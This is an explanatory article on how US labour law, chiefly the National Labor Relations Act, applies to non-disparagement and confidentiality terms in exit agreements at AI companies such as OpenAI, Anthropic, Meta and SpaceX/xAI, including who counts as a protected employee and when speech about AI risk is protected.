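# Challenging non-disparagement and nondisclosure terms in AI company exit agreements under US labour law

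## The exit agreements and the federal law on workers' rights

An exit agreement is a contract that a company offers to someone who is leaving. The company usually offers money or shares in return for a release, in which the employee gives up any legal claims against it. The employee often also has to promise not to criticise the company, reveal its business, or tell anyone what the contract contains. In the United States, several bodies of law limit such promises. The main federal one is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 (NLRA), which protects employees who act together over their working conditions and is enforced by a federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). These limits matter for artificial intelligence because former staff are among the few people who can tell outsiders how an AI company handles risk.

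### OpenAI in May 2024

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published by the news site Vox on 17 May 2024, described the exit agreement OpenAI gave departing employees. Signers promised not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. They also promised to keep the agreement secret, and even admitting to having signed it was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

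The stakes for an individual were high. Business Insider reported a base salary of $300,000 at OpenAI plus a yearly grant of around $500,000 in "profit participation units", the company's form of equity. OpenAI was a private company, so holders could not sell these units on a stock market and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company arranges.

In a sense, staff had agreed to these terms when they joined. The documents that came with their equity units gave departing employees sixty days to sign a general release or forfeit all their units. To a lawyer, a general release is little more than a waiver of legal claims, and few new hires seem to have given the requirement any thought. The leaked contract that staff received on departure, OpenAI (2024), is titled "General Release" and does release claims, but it also contains many paragraphs of non-disparagement and secrecy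 terms. In exchange, the employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested", which are units the employee already had.

In two cases that Vox reviewed for a follow-up story on 22 May, the termination documents expired after seven days rather than sixty. When one employee asked for another week, an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another employee asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

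One former employee turned down the first version and found a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped mentioning the cancellation of his units and wrote instead that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. This would have nearly the same effect as cancelling the units, since he would own equity in a private company with no way to turn it into money. The founding documents of the entity that holds staff equity, which chief executive Sam Altman signed in April 2023, gave the company this power.

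Altman apologised publicly on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, though Kwon's name is on the leaked departure letter that sets out the sixty-day condition. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly, said he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum to leave without signing. Kokotajlo's account and Altman's can both be true if Kokotajlo left expecting to lose his units and OpenAI never cancelled them.

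OpenAI then told Vox on 22 May that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". On 23 May it wrote to former employees individually. According to CNBC (2024), which saw the memo, OpenAI promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and not to enforce non-disparagement terms or non-solicitation terms (promises not to lure away staff or business).

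The exception covered mutual non-disparagement terms, in which the company also promises not to disparage the employee. OpenAI makes no such promise in the leaked standard contract, so the people still bound were presumably those who had negotiated their own terms, and they may well have been the more senior employees. Their number is not public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported only that "a majority" of former employees were released. The press accounts of the memo do not mention any release from the separate promises to keep business information secret.

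The number of people who signed is also uncertain. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an incomplete list of former staff that appeared online soon afterwards, estimates that over 500 did, of whom five had by then publicly reported their release. The Information has since reported that the exit policy is gone, and that whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to look into it. But OpenAI acted in May 2024 because of a week of bad press and angry staff. No court or agency had ruled that the contract was unlawful, so the episode did not settle whether such terms are legal.

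### Exit terms at other AI developers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also had secret non-disparagement terms, though with less money at stake. Neel Nanda, a researcher who worked there for six months and left in mid-2022, confirmed online that he had signed one. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, he explained that he received a cash payment in return and had no equity that could be threatened. In hindsight, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak. At his request, Anthropic released him from both the non-disparagement term and the promise to keep it secret.

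Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, gave the company's account in a public forum in mid-2024. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some contracts outside the US, but had never tied them to vested equity. The company had been removing the terms since 1 June, according to McCandlish, and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Anyone who had signed such an agreement was now free to say so. McCandlish at first called some of the old agreements "unclear" on whether signers could mention them, but Nanda and others replied that theirs had clearly forbidden it. Like OpenAI, Anthropic made an exception for mutual agreements, saying it would continue to honour its obligations under them.

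Meta, which develops the Llama models, is the one large AI developer whose exit terms have led to a ruling under the NLRA. It laid off 7,511 US employees between August 2022 and February 2023, and 7,236 of them, about 96%, signed a separation agreement that gave them extra severance pay in exchange for limits on what they could say, according to KGUN 9's *Judge says Meta's mass layoff separation agreements were unlawful*. The agreement barred them from making "disparaging, critical, or otherwise detrimental comments" to anyone about Meta's products, its operation or how they came to leave, according to the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Sections of Separation Agreement Were Overly Broad Despite Savings Clause*. They could show the terms only to a spouse, close family and a few others. The agreement also had a savings clause, which preserves whatever rights the law already gives the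 signer. OpenAI's contract has similar clauses.

In July 2024 an NLRB judge, Andrew Gollin, found both of Meta's terms unlawful despite the savings clause. He recommended that Meta stop using them and tell everyone who had signed that it would not enforce them. Meta objected, and the NLRB's docket, *Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023), still listed the case as open in 2026, so the ruling is not final. The case concerned mass layoffs across the company rather than departures from an AI laboratory, but Meta drafts the contracts for both. Meta still seems willing to use such terms. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, has outside reviewers grade developers, and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable on paper but "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement".

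The public record on Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, concerns non-compete terms, which stop a leaver from joining a rival for a period. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) described such terms, in some senior cases with a full year of paid leave. Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* reproduced a statement in which Google defended its employment contracts as normal for the market. There appears to be no public account of non-disparagement terms at DeepMind, but they may still exist, since there was no public account of OpenAI's before May 2024 either.

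Nothing appears to be public about exit terms at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but there are public allegations about those at SpaceX, his rocket company, which has since merged with xAI. In March 2024, NLRB prosecutors accused SpaceX of making workers sign unlawful confidentiality and non-disparagement terms to get severance pay, as Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk made SpaceX workers sign illegal severance agreements, NLRB says*. In February 2026, the agency dropped a separate case over SpaceX's firing of eight engineers, saying it had no jurisdiction over the company. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX* (2026), this suggested that the agency would keep away from SpaceX in future. The same reasoning would defeat the severance complaint. It is unclear whether that reasoning now also applies to people who work on AI in the merged company.

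Since 2024 the companies have said more about their whistleblowing policies than about their exit contracts. In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a November survey, OpenAI pointed to a public policy on raising concerns, while Anthropic and xAI said they had unpublished policies. Anthropic told the institute that it planned to share more soon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), and The Information has since reported further steps by both Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that xAI did not answer the institute's 2026 survey. A whistleblowing policy describes how to report a problem and promises no retaliation, but it is a poor guide to what departing employees have to sign, because a company can publish an excellent policy and keep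 using its old exit contract.

### Four kinds of term

In the public argument in 2024, people often used "NDA" for everything in these contracts, but the law treats the various promises differently. The examples below use simplified wording and are not quotations from any company's agreement.

| Term | What the employee promises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement | Not to criticise the company or people connected with it | "I will not make negative statements about the company, its products or its officers." |
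| Confidentiality-of-agreement | Not to reveal what the exit agreement contains, or that it exists | "I will not tell anyone except my lawyer, my accountant and my spouse about this agreement." |
| Nondisclosure | Not to reveal the company's business information | "I will not disclose trade secrets, source code or unreleased research." |
| Non-assistance | Not to help others bring claims against the company or take part in investigations of it | "I will not help any other person pursue a claim against the company." |

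Truth is no defence to most non-disparagement terms, because an accurate statement can still disparage. This is the main difference from defamation law, which already gives a company a remedy against damaging falsehoods. A nondisclosure term often protects information that the company is entitled to protect, and the dispute is usually over how broadly the term defines "confidential". A confidentiality-of-agreement term can have a large effect, although it looks like the most harmless of the four. If leavers cannot mention the contract, current employees cannot learn from them what they will be asked to sign, and the public cannot tell whether a former employee is silent because they are content or because a contract requires it. OpenAI's terms lasted for about five years under such secrecy, then only about a week after it ended.

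### The National Labor Relations Act and the NLRB

Challenges to exit agreements under the NLRA rest almost entirely on two provisions. Section 7 gives employees the right to form and join unions, to bargain collectively, and to engage in "other concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". Section 8(a)(1) makes it an unfair labour practice for an employer to interfere with, restrain or coerce employees who use those rights. An exit agreement raises a problem under the Act when its wording would stop someone from doing something Section 7 protects.

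Congress gave the Section 7 rights to "employees", whether or not they belong to a union. Four engineers with no union who write jointly to their manager about night shifts are engaged in concerted activity, for which their employer may not punish them. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's *NLRB Rules Severance Agreements with Confidentiality Provisions Violate Employee NLRA Rights* accordingly describes most private employers as covered, unionised or not. This matters a great deal for AI companies, where unions are rare. But managers and supervisors have no Section 7 rights, as another law firm's note, Proskauer's *Drafter Beware*, warned. The Act also excludes employers covered by the Railway Labor Act, a statute for railways and airlines, and SpaceX avoided the Act through this exclusion.

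Section 7 protects speech because of its connection with work, regardless of its value to the public. An employee who tells a reporter that the company underpays its contractors has a familiar kind of claim, since the right extends to channels outside the company. Warning the same reporter that a new model could help someone build a weapon may be far more important, but the employee may have a weaker claim under this statute.

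An employer can violate Section 8(a)(1) without punishing anyone, if its conduct would reasonably tend to discourage employees from using their rights. On that basis, the NLRB decided in *McLaren Macomb* in February 2023 that merely offering an exit agreement with overly broad terms can be unlawful. David Carlson, one of the laid-off Meta employees, filed his case the day after the decision.

The NLRB is several bodies, so a report that it "ruled" on something could refer to any of them. A case begins with a charge, an accusation that anyone may file with a regional office. Carlson's went to Region 19 in Seattle. Regional staff investigate the charge. If they find merit and the company will not settle, the region issues a complaint, which is the formal case. If they find no merit, they dismiss the charge, and the person who filed it can appeal to the General Counsel in Washington. This process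 can take more than a year. According to the NLRB's *Meta Platforms* (2025) docket, someone filed a separate charge against Meta in February 2025, the region dismissed it in April 2026, and the appeal was pending a month later. An employee who loses an appeal to the General Counsel has nowhere else to take the charge, because courts do not review a refusal to prosecute and the NLRA gives individuals no right to sue the employer themselves.

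The General Counsel is the agency's chief prosecutor and decides which charges go forward, but does not make the law. In February 2025, the acting General Counsel, William Cowen, withdrew a memorandum from the previous administration that had told regional offices how to enforce *McLaren Macomb*. The decision remained binding precedent, as the law firm Perkins Coie (2026) pointed out, because only the Board can overturn it. A General Counsel who is reluctant to enforce a precedent can still matter a lot in practice, because an employee can do very little with it if no one is willing to bring the case.

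Once there is a complaint, an administrative law judge hears the evidence and applies the Board's existing precedent. Either side may then take the case to the Board, which has up to five members appointed by the President, by filing objections called exceptions. If neither side objects, the Board normally adopts the judge's decision unchanged. In the NLRB's *Prime Communications, LP and Spencer D. Smith* (2026), another case about an exit agreement, the Board ruled in April 2026, more than twenty-one months after the judge's decision in June 2024. The employee's side won. But as Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* (2026) explained, two of the three members who decided the case said they were open to reconsidering *McLaren Macomb*. They followed it because the Board by tradition overturns precedent only with three votes.

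The Board cannot enforce its own orders. If a company refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court of appeals to compel it. A party that lost before the Board can also ask such a court to set the decision aside, and the court may send the case back. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, sent back a case about a grocery chain's arbitration policy. The NLRB (2026) reported that in August 2026 a majority of the Board let the company restrict what employees could reveal about the content and outcome of an arbitration. The decision did not concern an exit agreement, but it suggests that the present majority is somewhat tolerant of secrecy terms.

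A former employee who wants to use this machinery against an exit agreement has to answer five questions, roughly in this order:

1. Does the Act cover the person? A researcher with no staff probably passes. A team leader who could hire and fire probably does not, whatever the contract contains.
2. Would the term restrict speech that Section 7 protects? Complaints about pay or hours are easy cases, and warnings about what an AI system might do to the public are hard ones.
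3. Does the wording fail the Board's current test? Here the breadth of the promise matters, and so does any savings clause.
4. Is the charge in time? The Act allows only six months from the unfair practice, which is awkward when the contract forbids the signer to discuss it and lasts for life.
5. What would winning achieve? In Meta's case the judge recommended that the company drop the terms and notify more than seven thousand people. A leaver who wants to speak freely may need nothing more, but one who gave up equity rather than sign will want the equity back.

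## Who the National Labor Relations Act protects

The NLRA protects "employees", a term that covers nearly everyone who works for a private employer, with several exceptions. The statute, in govinfo's *Title 29—Labor*, excludes supervisors, independent contractors, farm labourers, domestic workers, people who work for a parent or spouse, and anyone whose employer is a government body or is subject to the Railway Labor Act. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers, whom the statute doesn't list. The Act generally doesn't apply outside the United States, so a researcher in an American company's London office has to rely on British law.

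A person outside the Act's definition of "employee" has no Section 7 rights that an exit agreement could restrict. They can still file a charge, because anyone may do so. For example, a former head of research who received the company's standard contract could challenge its terms on the grounds that engineers received the same contract. If the charge succeeded, the engineers would be released from the unlawful terms, but the head of research probably would not.

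The Act does not protect someone who tests AI models for a federal agency or studies them at a state university, because government bodies are not employers under the Act. Private universities are, and the Board recognised the bargaining rights of their student workers in a 2016 decision on Columbia University. The Board may now reconsider that decision, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*. A doctoral student who takes a paid summer job at an AI company is more securely protected, as an ordinary employee of that company.

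### Professionals, supervisors and managers

A doctorate or a high salary does not exclude an employee from the Act. Section 2(12) defines a "professional employee" as someone whose work is mainly intellectual and varied, requires constant discretion, and needs advanced knowledge usually gained through long specialised study. That fairly describes a machine-learning researcher. Professionals get some special treatment in union elections but otherwise have the same rights as other employees the Act covers.

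Congress removed supervisors from the Act's protection in 1947, in response to a recent Supreme Court ruling that they counted as employees. Section 2(11) lists twelve powers over other employees: hiring, dismissing, promoting, transferring, suspending, laying off, recalling, rewarding, disciplining, assigning and responsibly directing them, and settling their grievances. In *Oakwood Healthcare, Inc.* (2006), the NLRB explained that a person is a supervisor if they hold any one of these powers, or can effectively recommend its use, provided they hold it in the employer's interest and need independent judgment to exercise it. The party claiming that someone is a supervisor must prove it, and in a dispute over an exit agreement that party is normally the company.

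*Oakwood* concerned nurses at a Michigan hospital who took charge of a ward for a shift, for an extra $1.50 an hour, and decided which colleagues would look after which patients. The Board treated these decisions as a power to "assign" and held that the twelve nurses who ran their wards on every shift were supervisors, which put them outside the Act. Nurses who took turns in the role remained protected. The Board defined assigning as giving someone a place, a time or a significant overall duty. This includes giving a nurse the regular job of handing out medicine to a group of patients, but not telling the nurse to give one patient a sedative now. The case arose from a union election, but *Guideline Memorandum Concerning Oakwood Healthcare, Inc* (2007), by the then General Counsel, Ronald Meisburg, gave regional offices guidance on using the same definitions in unfair labour practice cases.

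The term "independent judgment" is hard to apply in technical workplaces. The Board once held that nurses did not exercise independent judgment when they used ordinary professional judgment to direct less skilled staff. The Supreme Court rejected that view in *NLRB v. Kentucky River Community Care* (2001). According to the law firm Littler's summary of the ruling, the test is how much discretion a person has, regardless of whether that discretion is professional or technical. A senior researcher who runs a team therefore cannot stay within the Act merely by showing that every decision was technical.

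The exclusion of managers comes from *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), a case about buyers in a company's purchasing department. The Supreme Court held that Congress meant to exclude everyone who sets management policy and puts it into effect, even if they supervise no one. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Court decided by five votes to four that the exclusion could cover professionals. Yeshiva's full-time professors decided which courses to offer, how to teach and grade them, and in effect which students to admit. The Court thought this amounted to running the university.

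*Yeshiva* also sets a limit that helps technical staff, because professionals remain employees if their decisions go no further than the routine duties of their assigned projects. The Court gave the example of an architect or engineer who leads a project team, even one who does much of the planning and evaluates the other members.

### Five jobs at an AI company

The Massachusetts Bar Association's *Much ado about nothing* pointed out after *Oakwood* that a person's actual functions decide whether they are a supervisor. A company therefore cannot take its engineers outside the Act just by giving them more senior titles.

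A research engineer with no reports is almost certainly an employee. To show otherwise, the company would have to identify one of the twelve powers in the job, most likely hiring, since engineers often interview applicants. But the Board generally treats a recommendation as "effective" only if superiors act on it without investigating it themselves. One interviewer's score on a panel of six would not meet that standard. Directing many AI agents would not make the engineer a supervisor either, because the statutory powers have to be over "other employees".

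A technical lead who assigns work may or may not be a supervisor. A lead who weighs the team's skills before giving a colleague the company's biological-risk evaluations for the next six months appears to be assigning work with independent judgment. Deciding only which evaluation the colleague should run first, or passing on a manager's plan, does not appear to meet that test. The company might argue instead that the lead "responsibly directs" the team. It would then have to show that the lead can correct other people's work and will face personal consequences, such as a poor performance review, if they do it badly. Littler reported that in *Croft Metals*, decided alongside *Oakwood*, the Board found that "leads" in a manufacturing plant were not supervisors. An AI lead probably has more discretion than a factory lead, so the case is only a partial guide. How often the lead does these things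 also matters, as it did for the nurses who took turns.

The Act usually does not protect the head of a safety team. The power to hire, dismiss or decide pay rises is enough on its own to exclude them. They might be protected at a small company where they have no staff, or where a vice-president independently investigates every personnel decision. Even then, the company could argue that they are a manager if they decide, for example, what tests a model must pass before release.

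That argument could also apply to less senior members of a safety team. The professors in *Yeshiva* lost their protection because the university let them make its important decisions. A company could make a similar argument if it gave its safety researchers, as a group, a real veto over releases, but researchers whose reports executives are free to ignore are plainly employees. Giving safety staff more influence may therefore weaken their rights under the Act. No case appears to have tested this at an AI company, and the project-team passage in *Yeshiva* gives most individual researchers a decent counterargument.

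Whether a policy director counts as a manager depends mainly on whether they make the company's policy or only help others make it. A director who decides which bills the company will support, and whose positions the chief executive routinely adopts, is probably a manager even with no staff. An analyst who drafts briefings for someone else's decision is not, even if their title is "director". Useful evidence would include who approves public positions and how often the leadership has rejected the person's advice.

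The Act excludes independent contractors, but a contract data annotator, who labels examples or rates a model's answers, is not excluded just because the agreement uses the word "contractor". The Board applies a common-law test to the whole working relationship: who controls how the work is done, who provides the tools, how long the arrangement lasts, how pay is calculated, and whether the work is part of the company's regular business. An annotator who logs in for set shifts, follows a detailed rulebook and answers to a quality reviewer looks like an employee, while one who picks up tasks when they like from several competing platforms looks more like a contractor. The Board made contractor status easier to prove in 2019 by giving more weight to a worker's chance to run their own business, and harder again in 2023 by giving it less.

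Many annotators are employees of an outside staffing firm. They have Section 7 rights, and any exit agreement will normally come from that firm. The AI company may still be liable, because the Act's definition of "employee" is not limited to the staff of "a particular employer".

### People who have already left

In *Briggs Manufacturing* (1947), the Board held that the Act's definition of "employee" covers former employees, employees of other companies and even job applicants. This matters because many people receive an exit agreement after their last day, and a company might argue that they are no longer employees.

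In *Prime Communications, LP* (2026), the NLRB adopted a judge's ruling in favour of a former employee who filed his charge more than three years after leaving. Spencer Smith, a financial operations analyst at a Texas phone retailer, resigned on 14 November 2019 after a human resources officer told him he would otherwise lose his job. Twelve days later, the company sent him a severance agreement, which he signed the same day for $5,000. Among other terms, it barred him from contacting anyone who worked there. He filed his charge in January 2023. The judge quoted *Briggs* in explaining whom the Act protects.

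However, leaving a job presumably does not turn a supervisor into an employee under the Act, so a research director who resigns has no better claim over their employment contract than they had before.

### When mistreating a supervisor breaks the Act

Action against a supervisor is unlawful in a few situations, because of its effect on employees. In the leading case, *Parker-Robb Chevrolet* (1982), the Board upheld a car dealer's dismissal of a supervisor. It abandoned the approach of earlier decisions, which had sometimes protected supervisors whom a company fired as part of a wider campaign against its staff. It kept protection for supervisors who lose their jobs for giving evidence in an NLRB case or an employee's grievance, for refusing to commit an unfair labour practice, or for failing to stop employees from unionising.

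Refusing to commit an unfair labour practice is the most relevant situation here. If an exit agreement is unlawful, sending it out is an unfair labour practice, so the company may not fire a human resources manager for refusing to do so. The General Counsel's 2023 memorandum on *McLaren Macomb* made this point and also suggested that a severance agreement might be unlawful if it stopped a supervisor from taking part in an NLRB case. The agency has since withdrawn the memorandum, but *Parker-Robb* does not depend on it.

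None of this gives a departing head of safety a right to criticise the company. *Parker-Robb* does not protect a supervisor who goes to the press about a dangerous model, or who refuses to sign a non-disparagement term on their own behalf. Some state laws, including California's, cover supervisors.

### SpaceX and the Railway Labor Act

Job duties are irrelevant if the whole employer is outside the Act, as SpaceX said it was. NLRB prosecutors in Seattle issued a complaint about the company's exit terms on 20 March 2024. According to the *Complaint and Notice of Hearing*, SpaceX had offered the same severance agreement to every departing employee in the country since 2022. Signers could not reveal its terms to any current or former colleague, or make negative comments about their employment or how it ended. They also promised not to help any "current, former, or future" employee with a complaint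 against SpaceX unless a subpoena or court order compelled them. If compelled, they had to warn the company's lawyers early enough for SpaceX to oppose their testimony. The prosecutors wanted SpaceX to tell all these people in writing that it would not enforce the terms.

No judge ever ruled on the terms. SpaceX sued the agency the following month, and in August 2025 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order freezing the case while the company argued that the NLRB's structure was unconstitutional. The agency withdrew the complaint in December 2025. Brill (2025) reported in *NLRB Prosecutors Drop Challenge To SpaceX Severance Pact* that prosecutors told the Texas court that going on "would not effectuate the purposes" of the Act. William Cowen, the acting General Counsel, told reporters that the agency had asked itself "Is this the horse we want to ride on this issue?" and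 had decided that this was not the best case to take to the Supreme Court, according to Insurance Journal (2026). That reason concerns litigation tactics and leaves open whether the terms were lawful and whether the NLRA applies to SpaceX.

The coverage argument became central in the other case, which concerned eight engineers whom SpaceX fired after an open letter criticising Elon Musk. In January 2024 the company asked the NLRB to dismiss the case, arguing that SpaceX fell under the Railway Labor Act, which has covered airlines since 1936 and is administered by a separate agency, the National Mediation Board. The NLRB refused and deferred the question until it had heard evidence. Jennifer Abruzzo, the General Counsel under President Biden, had rejected the argument. After President Trump dismissed Abruzzo, Cowen asked the mediation board for its view, according to Proskauer's *What's Next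 After NLRB Dismissal of SpaceX Suit*. The request mattered because the NLRB gives the mediation board's opinions "substantial deference", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *A Ceasefire in the Jurisdictional (Star) Wars* (2025).

The National Mediation Board's opinion, *53 NMB No. 8* (2026), came on 14 January and favoured SpaceX. The Railway Labor Act covers every "common carrier by air" in interstate or foreign commerce, and every air carrier that transports mail under a government contract. The board reasoned that a rocket is an air carrier because, on its way up, it passes through the airspace that aeroplanes use. The engineers argued that Congress had never extended the law to space travel. But Congress had not mentioned helicopters either, and the board has applied the law to helicopter companies since 1957.

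The engineers had a better argument on the word "common", which means a carrier offers its services to the public at large. They said SpaceX chooses its customers. The mediation board answered that the company advertises launches on its website, invites anyone to email its sales team, uses standard contracts and has carried payloads for more than 225 commercial customers. It added that an airline may serve a small and wealthy market and still be a common carrier. The board relied on the letters and care packages that SpaceX takes to astronauts on the International Space Station to answer the mail question.

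An NLRB regional director relied on this opinion to dismiss the engineers' charges in February, and the General Counsel's office rejected an appeal on 26 May, according to the docket of one of their cases, the NLRB's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp*. The Fifth Circuit dismissed SpaceX's own appeal in June because no live dispute remained, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Tosses SpaceX Appeal in NLRB Suit After NMB Jurisdiction Decision* (2026). So the five-member Board has never decided that SpaceX is outside the NLRA, and no court has reviewed the mediation board's reasoning. A future General Counsel could take a different view. Meanwhile, SpaceX staff are covered by a law that "lacks equivalent protections" for collective action, according to Insurance Journal's *Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX* (2026).

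### Staff of SpaceXAI

China Daily's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026) reports that Musk announced in May 2026 that xAI would stop being a separate company and become "SpaceXAI, the AI products from SpaceX". SpaceX's prospectus, the *S-1/A*, accordingly treats AI as a segment of its business, and mentions a policy of having employees and contractors sign confidentiality agreements. Someone who trains Grok, the company's chatbot, therefore seems to work for an employer over which the NLRB has said it has no jurisdiction.

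They have an argument for being covered anyway. The mediation board's conclusion applies to SpaceX and its employees "involved in space transportation operations". In a footnote, the board discussed a 1963 Ninth Circuit ruling that the Railway Labor Act did not cover staff of the airline Pan Am who maintained a nuclear research station, because their work had nothing to do with flying. The board did not apply that ruling because nobody had claimed that the eight engineers worked on anything other than space transport. A Grok engineer could make that claim, and so could many people at the Redmond office in the severance complaint, where SpaceX makes satellite communication systems.

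SpaceX would presumably rely on the wording of the Railway Labor Act, which covers anyone who performs "any work as an employee" of an air carrier. When a carrier owns a separate company, the mediation board normally asks whether that company's staff do work that airline employees traditionally do, and training language models is not such work. The reorganisation helps SpaceX because the board may not ask this once the same people are on the carrier's own payroll. The important facts would be which legal entity employs the person and whether their work supports launches or only the AI products. An exit agreement that xAI issued while it was independent should be easier to challenge under the NLRA, though the six-month limit on filing charges may prevent a challenge.

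The Grok engineer's legal argument seems at least as strong as the company's. But the case would have to go through the General Counsel's office, which rejected the fired SpaceX engineers' appeal in May, and nobody can force that office to prosecute. A SpaceXAI employee who wants to challenge an exit agreement would probably do better under state law. The fired engineers are also suing under California law for harassment and retaliation, and that case is continuing after SpaceX failed to move it into private arbitration (Santiago, 2026, *SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers' harassment case into arbitration*).

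## When speech about AI risk counts as protected activity

Section 7 protects covered employees' "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", not everything they say about their company. The employee must act with or for colleagues, and the subject must bear on employees' interests as employees. Someone who warns the public about a dangerous AI model can often meet the first requirement. The second is much harder to meet, and employees lost on it in the two closest cases of 2026.

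### Acting with or for colleagues

The Act does not define "concerted". The Board's definition comes from its two *Meyers Industries* decisions, about a worker who refused to drive an unsafe vehicle. The Third Circuit traced the definition's history in *Miller Plastic Products Inc v. NLRB* (2025). In 1975 the Board had held that one employee's safety complaint was concerted even if no colleague openly supported it, because workplace safety law exists for everyone's benefit. The Board abandoned this view in the first *Meyers* decision, in 1984, and required an employee to act "with or on the authority of other employees". The driver lost because he had acted only for himself, even though safety regulations supported his refusal. In the second decision, in 1986, the Board kept the definition but explained that it covers a lone employee who tries to start group action or who brings "truly group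 complaints" to management.

Under the 1975 view, a lone AI researcher could have argued that a warning about a disaster is made on behalf of everyone at the company, because the disaster would harm them all. *Meyers* rules out that argument. However important the issue, the employee needs some evidence that colleagues shared the concern or that the employee was trying to get them to act.

The evidence that a complaint was concerted can be fairly thin. Ronald Vincer, who worked at a plastics factory in Pennsylvania, complained at a staff meeting in March 2020 that the factory lacked proper COVID-19 precautions and that employees should not be working. The company fired him eight days later. Nobody had asked Vincer to speak for them, and a colleague testified that he complained more than anyone else. But several other people at the meeting had also doubted that the factory was an essential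 business, and the Third Circuit agreed with the Board that his complaint was concerted. The court sent back the separate question of whether the company would have fired him anyway.

The Board used Vincer's case to abandon five factors it had adopted in 2019, such as whether the employee spoke at a meeting where the employer announced a decision, and went back to weighing all the evidence (NLRB, *Board Returns to Totality of Circumstances Test for Determining Concerted Activity*). The present General Counsel, Crystal Carey (2026), said in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* that she plans to ask the Board to revisit the decision, though regional offices must apply it in the meantime. Republicans now have a 3-1 majority on the Board, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis, so the three votes needed to overturn the decision may be available. Overturning it might not matter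 much, since all three members who decided Vincer's case thought his complaint was concerted under the 2019 factors too.

A public letter from a dozen former AI employees is plainly concerted, while a resignation post explaining one person's loss of faith in the leadership probably is not on its own. However, the Board treats an individual's statement as concerted if it is a "logical outgrowth" of something colleagues did or said together, so an old message thread in which five engineers raised the same worry could be important evidence.

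### The link to employees' own interests

The leading case on "mutual aid or protection" arose when a paper products company in Texas refused to let employees hand out a union newsletter because of two items in it. One urged employees to write to legislators to oppose adding a "right-to-work" law, which bars compulsory union membership, to the state constitution. The other criticised the President for vetoing a rise in the minimum wage and told readers to register to vote. The company's employees already earned more than the proposed minimum.

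In *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held 7–2 that the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who try to improve their lot as employees through channels outside the company, including legislatures and courts. They may also act in support of people who work for someone else, and the issue need not be one that their own employer controls. So an employee of an AI company does not lose protection just by going to a reporter or a senator.

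But the Court in *Eastex* assumed that the link to employees' interests can become "so attenuated" that the Act no longer applies, and it left the Board to decide case by case when that happens. The Court said that calling an issue political is not enough to remove protection, though some speech may be too purely political or too remote from employees' concerns. A former AI engineer who lobbies for a law against firing AI whistleblowers would clearly be covered by *Eastex*. Coverage is much less clear if the engineer lobbies for a law requiring a government licence to train large models.

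The closest older cases come from care homes and social services. In *Lutheran Social Service of Minnesota* (1980), employees objected to how their employer treated the people in its programme. In *Damon House* (1984), staff wrote a letter mainly criticising the living conditions of residents in a treatment programme. The Board found neither complaint protected because both concerned the quality of a service to other people, which it regards as management's business. The employees' motives were presumably good, but this did not change the outcome. An AI safety researcher who complains about what a model might do to its users is in much the same position.

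Helping someone outside the current workforce can still be protected activity. Sarah Raybon asked coworkers to support the rehiring of a former colleague who was waiting to renew a work permit. A judge held that this was neither concerted nor for mutual aid, but the NLRB disagreed in *American Federation for Children* (2023) and sent the case back. However, Raybon was trying to help a former and perhaps future coworker, which is different from trying to help the general public.

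### The mural in Koreatown

The Board's most useful recent decision for AI employees is about a mural. Sangho Hwang was the communications manager of a small non-profit serving Korean immigrants in Los Angeles. The organisation had joined a project to paint a mural about Black and Asian solidarity on its office building. Several staff disliked the early designs, which they thought had too little to do with Korean culture. The children in the project then chose a picture of two children playing on a peace sign, and management accepted it.

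On 31 August 2021 Hwang emailed the activist who ran the project, copying in colleagues. He called the peace symbol Eurocentric, complained that nothing in the design was Korean, and said some staff worried the office would look like a child care centre. The activist moved the mural elsewhere. The non-profit, which was short of money and had hoped the project would impress its donors, fired Hwang three days after the email.

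In *Korean Resource Center, Inc* (2026), the NLRB adopted a judge's decision that Hwang's firing was lawful. Hwang's email was concerted, since it grew out of complaints that colleagues had already made, and nobody disputed this before the Board. But the judge, Mara-Louise Anzalone, found that the email was not for mutual aid or protection, because Hwang was concerned with how the mural would look to clients and neighbours. The email did not mention working conditions, and Anzalone compared it to unsolicited advice from a public relations consultant.

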